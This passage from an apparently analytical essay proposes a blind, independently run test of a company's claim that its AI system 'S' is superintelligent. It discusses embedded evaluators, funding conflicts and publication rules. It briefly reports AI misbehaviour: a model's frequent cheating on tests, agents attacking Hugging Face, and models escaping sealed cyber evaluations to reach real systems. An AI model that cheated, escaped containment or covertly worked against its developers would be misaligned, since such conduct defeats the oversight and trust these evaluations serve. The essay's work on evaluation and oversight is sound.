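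OpenAI's approval requirement did not stop METR from reporting Sol's frequent cheating. But readers of an approved report can't tell what else the testers wanted to publish. The testers of S therefore need a contract that lets them publish the win rate without approval.

### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

In September 2026 the companies promised outsiders much more. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. Each company should have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls, monitoring and detection work, according to the accord.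 National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord isn't legally binding, doesn't name any auditors and doesn't set detailed standards for what they must test.

Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details its own.

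| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
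| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and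 that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

No one has asked these evaluators whether a model is better than people. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, all about whether models subvert their own or their successors' controls. The accord has "superintelligence" in its title, but an audit under it can't confirm a claim of superintelligence, because an auditor could find every control in order at a company whose model is no better than a graduate student.

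Embedded evaluators could still make a blind test much more reliable. They could confirm that the version of S under test is the frozen one and check when its training data ended. They could also count the variants and failed attempts that the company behind S never announced, which outsiders can't do. METR's access at Anthropic might be enough for this, but Transluce's probably isn't, because it covers only selected models and evaluations.

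In some ways a blind test also needs less access than a safety assessment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough, because severe risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. The claim about S concerns the quality of a finished system's work, so testers don't have to watch the company train it.

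They also don't need to publish its secrets. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That is a serious reason to withhold facts about training, but it doesn't apply to the judges' votes on S's plans, which reveal nothing about how the company built S.

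### Who pays the testers

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide describes an open letter in which several evaluators say that nobody should assess a company from the inside while doing other major business with it. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

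Testers who refuse payment can still depend on a company. METR is funded by donations, but the AI companies it works with give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two further conflicts that METR disclosed in its November report. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Disclosure lets readers allow for these pressures, but METR would still lose its main source of evidence if a company withdrew access.

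Companies can also influence evaluators through their own staff. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

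The test of S is less exposed to this kind of pressure, because the result depends on judges' votes rather than on what employees are willing to say. But the people who choose the topics, recruit the teams and hire the judges could still bias the result. The company should therefore pay for the test without choosing those people, and the testers should get the same fee whatever the verdict.

### A new leader every seven weeks

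Epoch AI found that the lead on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. Half of the leaders held it for about seven weeks or less. Even an evaluation without a human comparison group can take longer. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI.

Suppose the test of S takes six months: two to recruit and train the teams, two to write the plans and two to judge them. At the recent rate, the lead would change hands three or four times before the testers had a result. The company could then dismiss a failure by pointing out that it had already replaced S.

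A failure would still matter, because the company made its claim about S. If the company announced in January that S was superintelligent and the test shows in July that it wasn't, readers have good reason to doubt what the company says about the next model. They can't conclude that the next model would fail too, since it may be better. A pass would stay informative for longer, because newer models usually outperform older ones. If S passed, its successor would probably pass too, although it could be worse in one of the ten fields.

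The testers can also reuse the human plans, the most expensive part of the test. If the plans stay unpublished, a successor system can write its own for the same topics, and the testers pay only for new judging. The judging takes about 29,000 hours, a sixth of the time the human plans took.

This works only while the topics are secret and the science is current. S's developer may have seen the topics when S worked on them, and could train the successor on them. The testers should commission extra topics and human plans at the start and keep them for later models. After a year or so, other laboratories may have published the answers to many of the topics, and the human plans will have aged. The company should also keep S running so that judges can compare the successor with it directly. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly used an older Claude model to link newer ones to human experts.

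### Too few people who can judge

One of First Proof's organisers told Moskowitz that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Some correct proofs were so strange that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Others followed published papers so closely, without citing them, that a journal would have rejected them as plagiarism. A judge has to know the literature of a narrow specialty to notice the copying, and in many specialties only a few dozen people do.

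AI can do some of the reading, but not reliably. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate and used AI agents for much of the analysis. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

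Many of the people who could judge frontier work have ties to a developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate. The testers of S should apply the same rule to judges and also exclude anyone with equity in a rival, who would gain if S lost. If this leaves too few judges in a field, the testers can accept some with past ties, disclose those ties and report the win rate with and without their votes.

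The teams pose a related problem, because specialists increasingly work with AI every day. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that OpenAI's researchers now spend around $600 a day each on AI use. People who have worked that way for two years may have become worse at planning without a model. S would then beat an unaided team partly because the team was out of practice. It is also hard to verify that a specialist working at home for 40 hours hasn't asked a chatbot.

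The testers can let the teams use a fixed set of older models and say so when they state the claim. If the company insists on a baseline without AI, the teams need supervised computers and time to practise. Researchers could also collect plans made without AI now and keep them sealed for later tests, because suitable people will probably be harder to find each year.

### Abilities that nobody can test in the open

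If a company claimed that S was better than any human at breaking into computer networks or designing toxins, the testers couldn't post the tasks and the best answers online. Running the test could also cause harm. In 2026, supposedly sealed environments failed to contain several cyber evaluations, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real organisations' systems. Anthropic then temporarily halted external cyber evaluations. Such a halt is a precaution, but while it lasts, nobody outside the company can check its claims about its models' hacking skills.

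Public versions of a model may refuse dangerous requests. If judges compared S's refusals with specialists' answers, S would lose because of its safeguards, even if it had the ability being tested. To measure that ability, testers need a version without the safeguards, which the developer has good reason to give to very few people.

For these fields, security-cleared judges could work on isolated computers and publish only the number of tasks, the baseline and the win rate. Outsiders would have to trust the judges, as they have to trust SecureBio's review of Anthropic's risk report. It would be simpler for S to leave dangerous fields out of the ten. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would excel at many harmless subjects, so a test limited to those could still refute the claim.

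### What each side gains by not testing

Even a company that believes in S may prefer a demonstration to a blind test. Suppose an impressive demonstration adds $10 billion to the company's value, passing a blind test would raise that gain to $14 billion, and failing would reduce it to nothing. On average, the company gains from taking the test only if S's chance of passing is above 10/14, or about 71%. If S wins 75% of comparisons in every field, it passes the full test 90% of the time. But if the company is only 75% sure that S is that good, and S would almost certainly fail otherwise, the chance of passing is about 68% and the company should decline.

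So a refusal is some evidence of doubt, but it doesn't show that the company thinks its claim is false. The company has more reason to take the test if investors and journalists give less credit to untested claims. If the demonstration alone added only $5 billion, the company could expect to profit from the test as long as its chance of passing was above 36%.

Such incentives are currently strong. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing a public share offering that KSL said could be the largest ever. A company in that position would be unlikely to volunteer for a six-month experiment that it might fail.

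Sceptics can also benefit from avoiding a test. A critic who agrees to one may have to concede in public, while a critic who refuses can respond to each achievement by naming something else that machines can't do, as LeCun did when he responded to the Riemann proof by pointing to self-driving cars. Some of those replies are reasonable, but a critic who never says what result would be sufficient gives a company no reason to pay for a test.

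Before the test, the organisers could invite prominent critics to sign a short statement of what they would concede if S passed. The concession should cover only what a pass would show, so a critic could sign it and still deny that S is superintelligent.

### A workable arrangement

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators should try to verify or falsify specific claims that developers make about safety, and report publicly. The same approach would suit claims of superiority. For S, it could work like this once the two sides have agreed on a protocol:

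1. A nonprofit that neither builds nor sells AI runs the test. First Proof's foundation is a small precedent. It accepted money from Anthropic and OpenAI with no strings attached, and its directors and editors worked unpaid.
2. The company pays the whole cost, about $30 million including the judging, into an escrow account, which a third party controls. The third party pays the teams and judges as they finish their work, whatever the result. If the company withdraws, it doesn't get the money back.
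3. Specialists with no ties to the company write the topics. The nonprofit keeps them sealed and publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, so that nobody can swap topics later.
4. The company freezes S and publishes its fingerprint too. An embedded evaluator confirms that this version is the one answering, and reports how many variants the company tried beforehand.
5. S and the teams write their plans, and the judges compare them blind.
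6. The nonprofit publishes the verdict within 60 days of the last vote. The company may read the draft for two weeks and ask an arbiter to remove trade secrets or dangerous details. It can't remove a win rate, a count of topics or the fact that it withdrew.
7. The company keeps S available for two years, so that others can repeat parts of the test and compare later models with it.

AI companies may resist the sixth step's limit on delays. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible when assessors find a security hole, because criminals could exploit it. There is no comparable reason to delay publishing a low win rate in chemistry, since nobody could use it to attack the company.

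The nonprofit would need checking too. Avani Desai, head of the audit firm Schellman, asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. In the test of S, outsiders could do much of the auditing if the nonprofit released the masked plans and every vote. It would have to hold back the topics reserved for later models, and the human plans for any topic it meant to reuse.

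The company could still refuse to take part. If S is on sale, the nonprofit can buy access and run a smaller test, though without a guarantee that the model stays the same throughout. If S is available only inside the company, the nonprofit can publish its offer and the refusal. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could use those meetings to agree not to call any system superintelligent, in Bostrom's sense, without offering it for a test of this kind.
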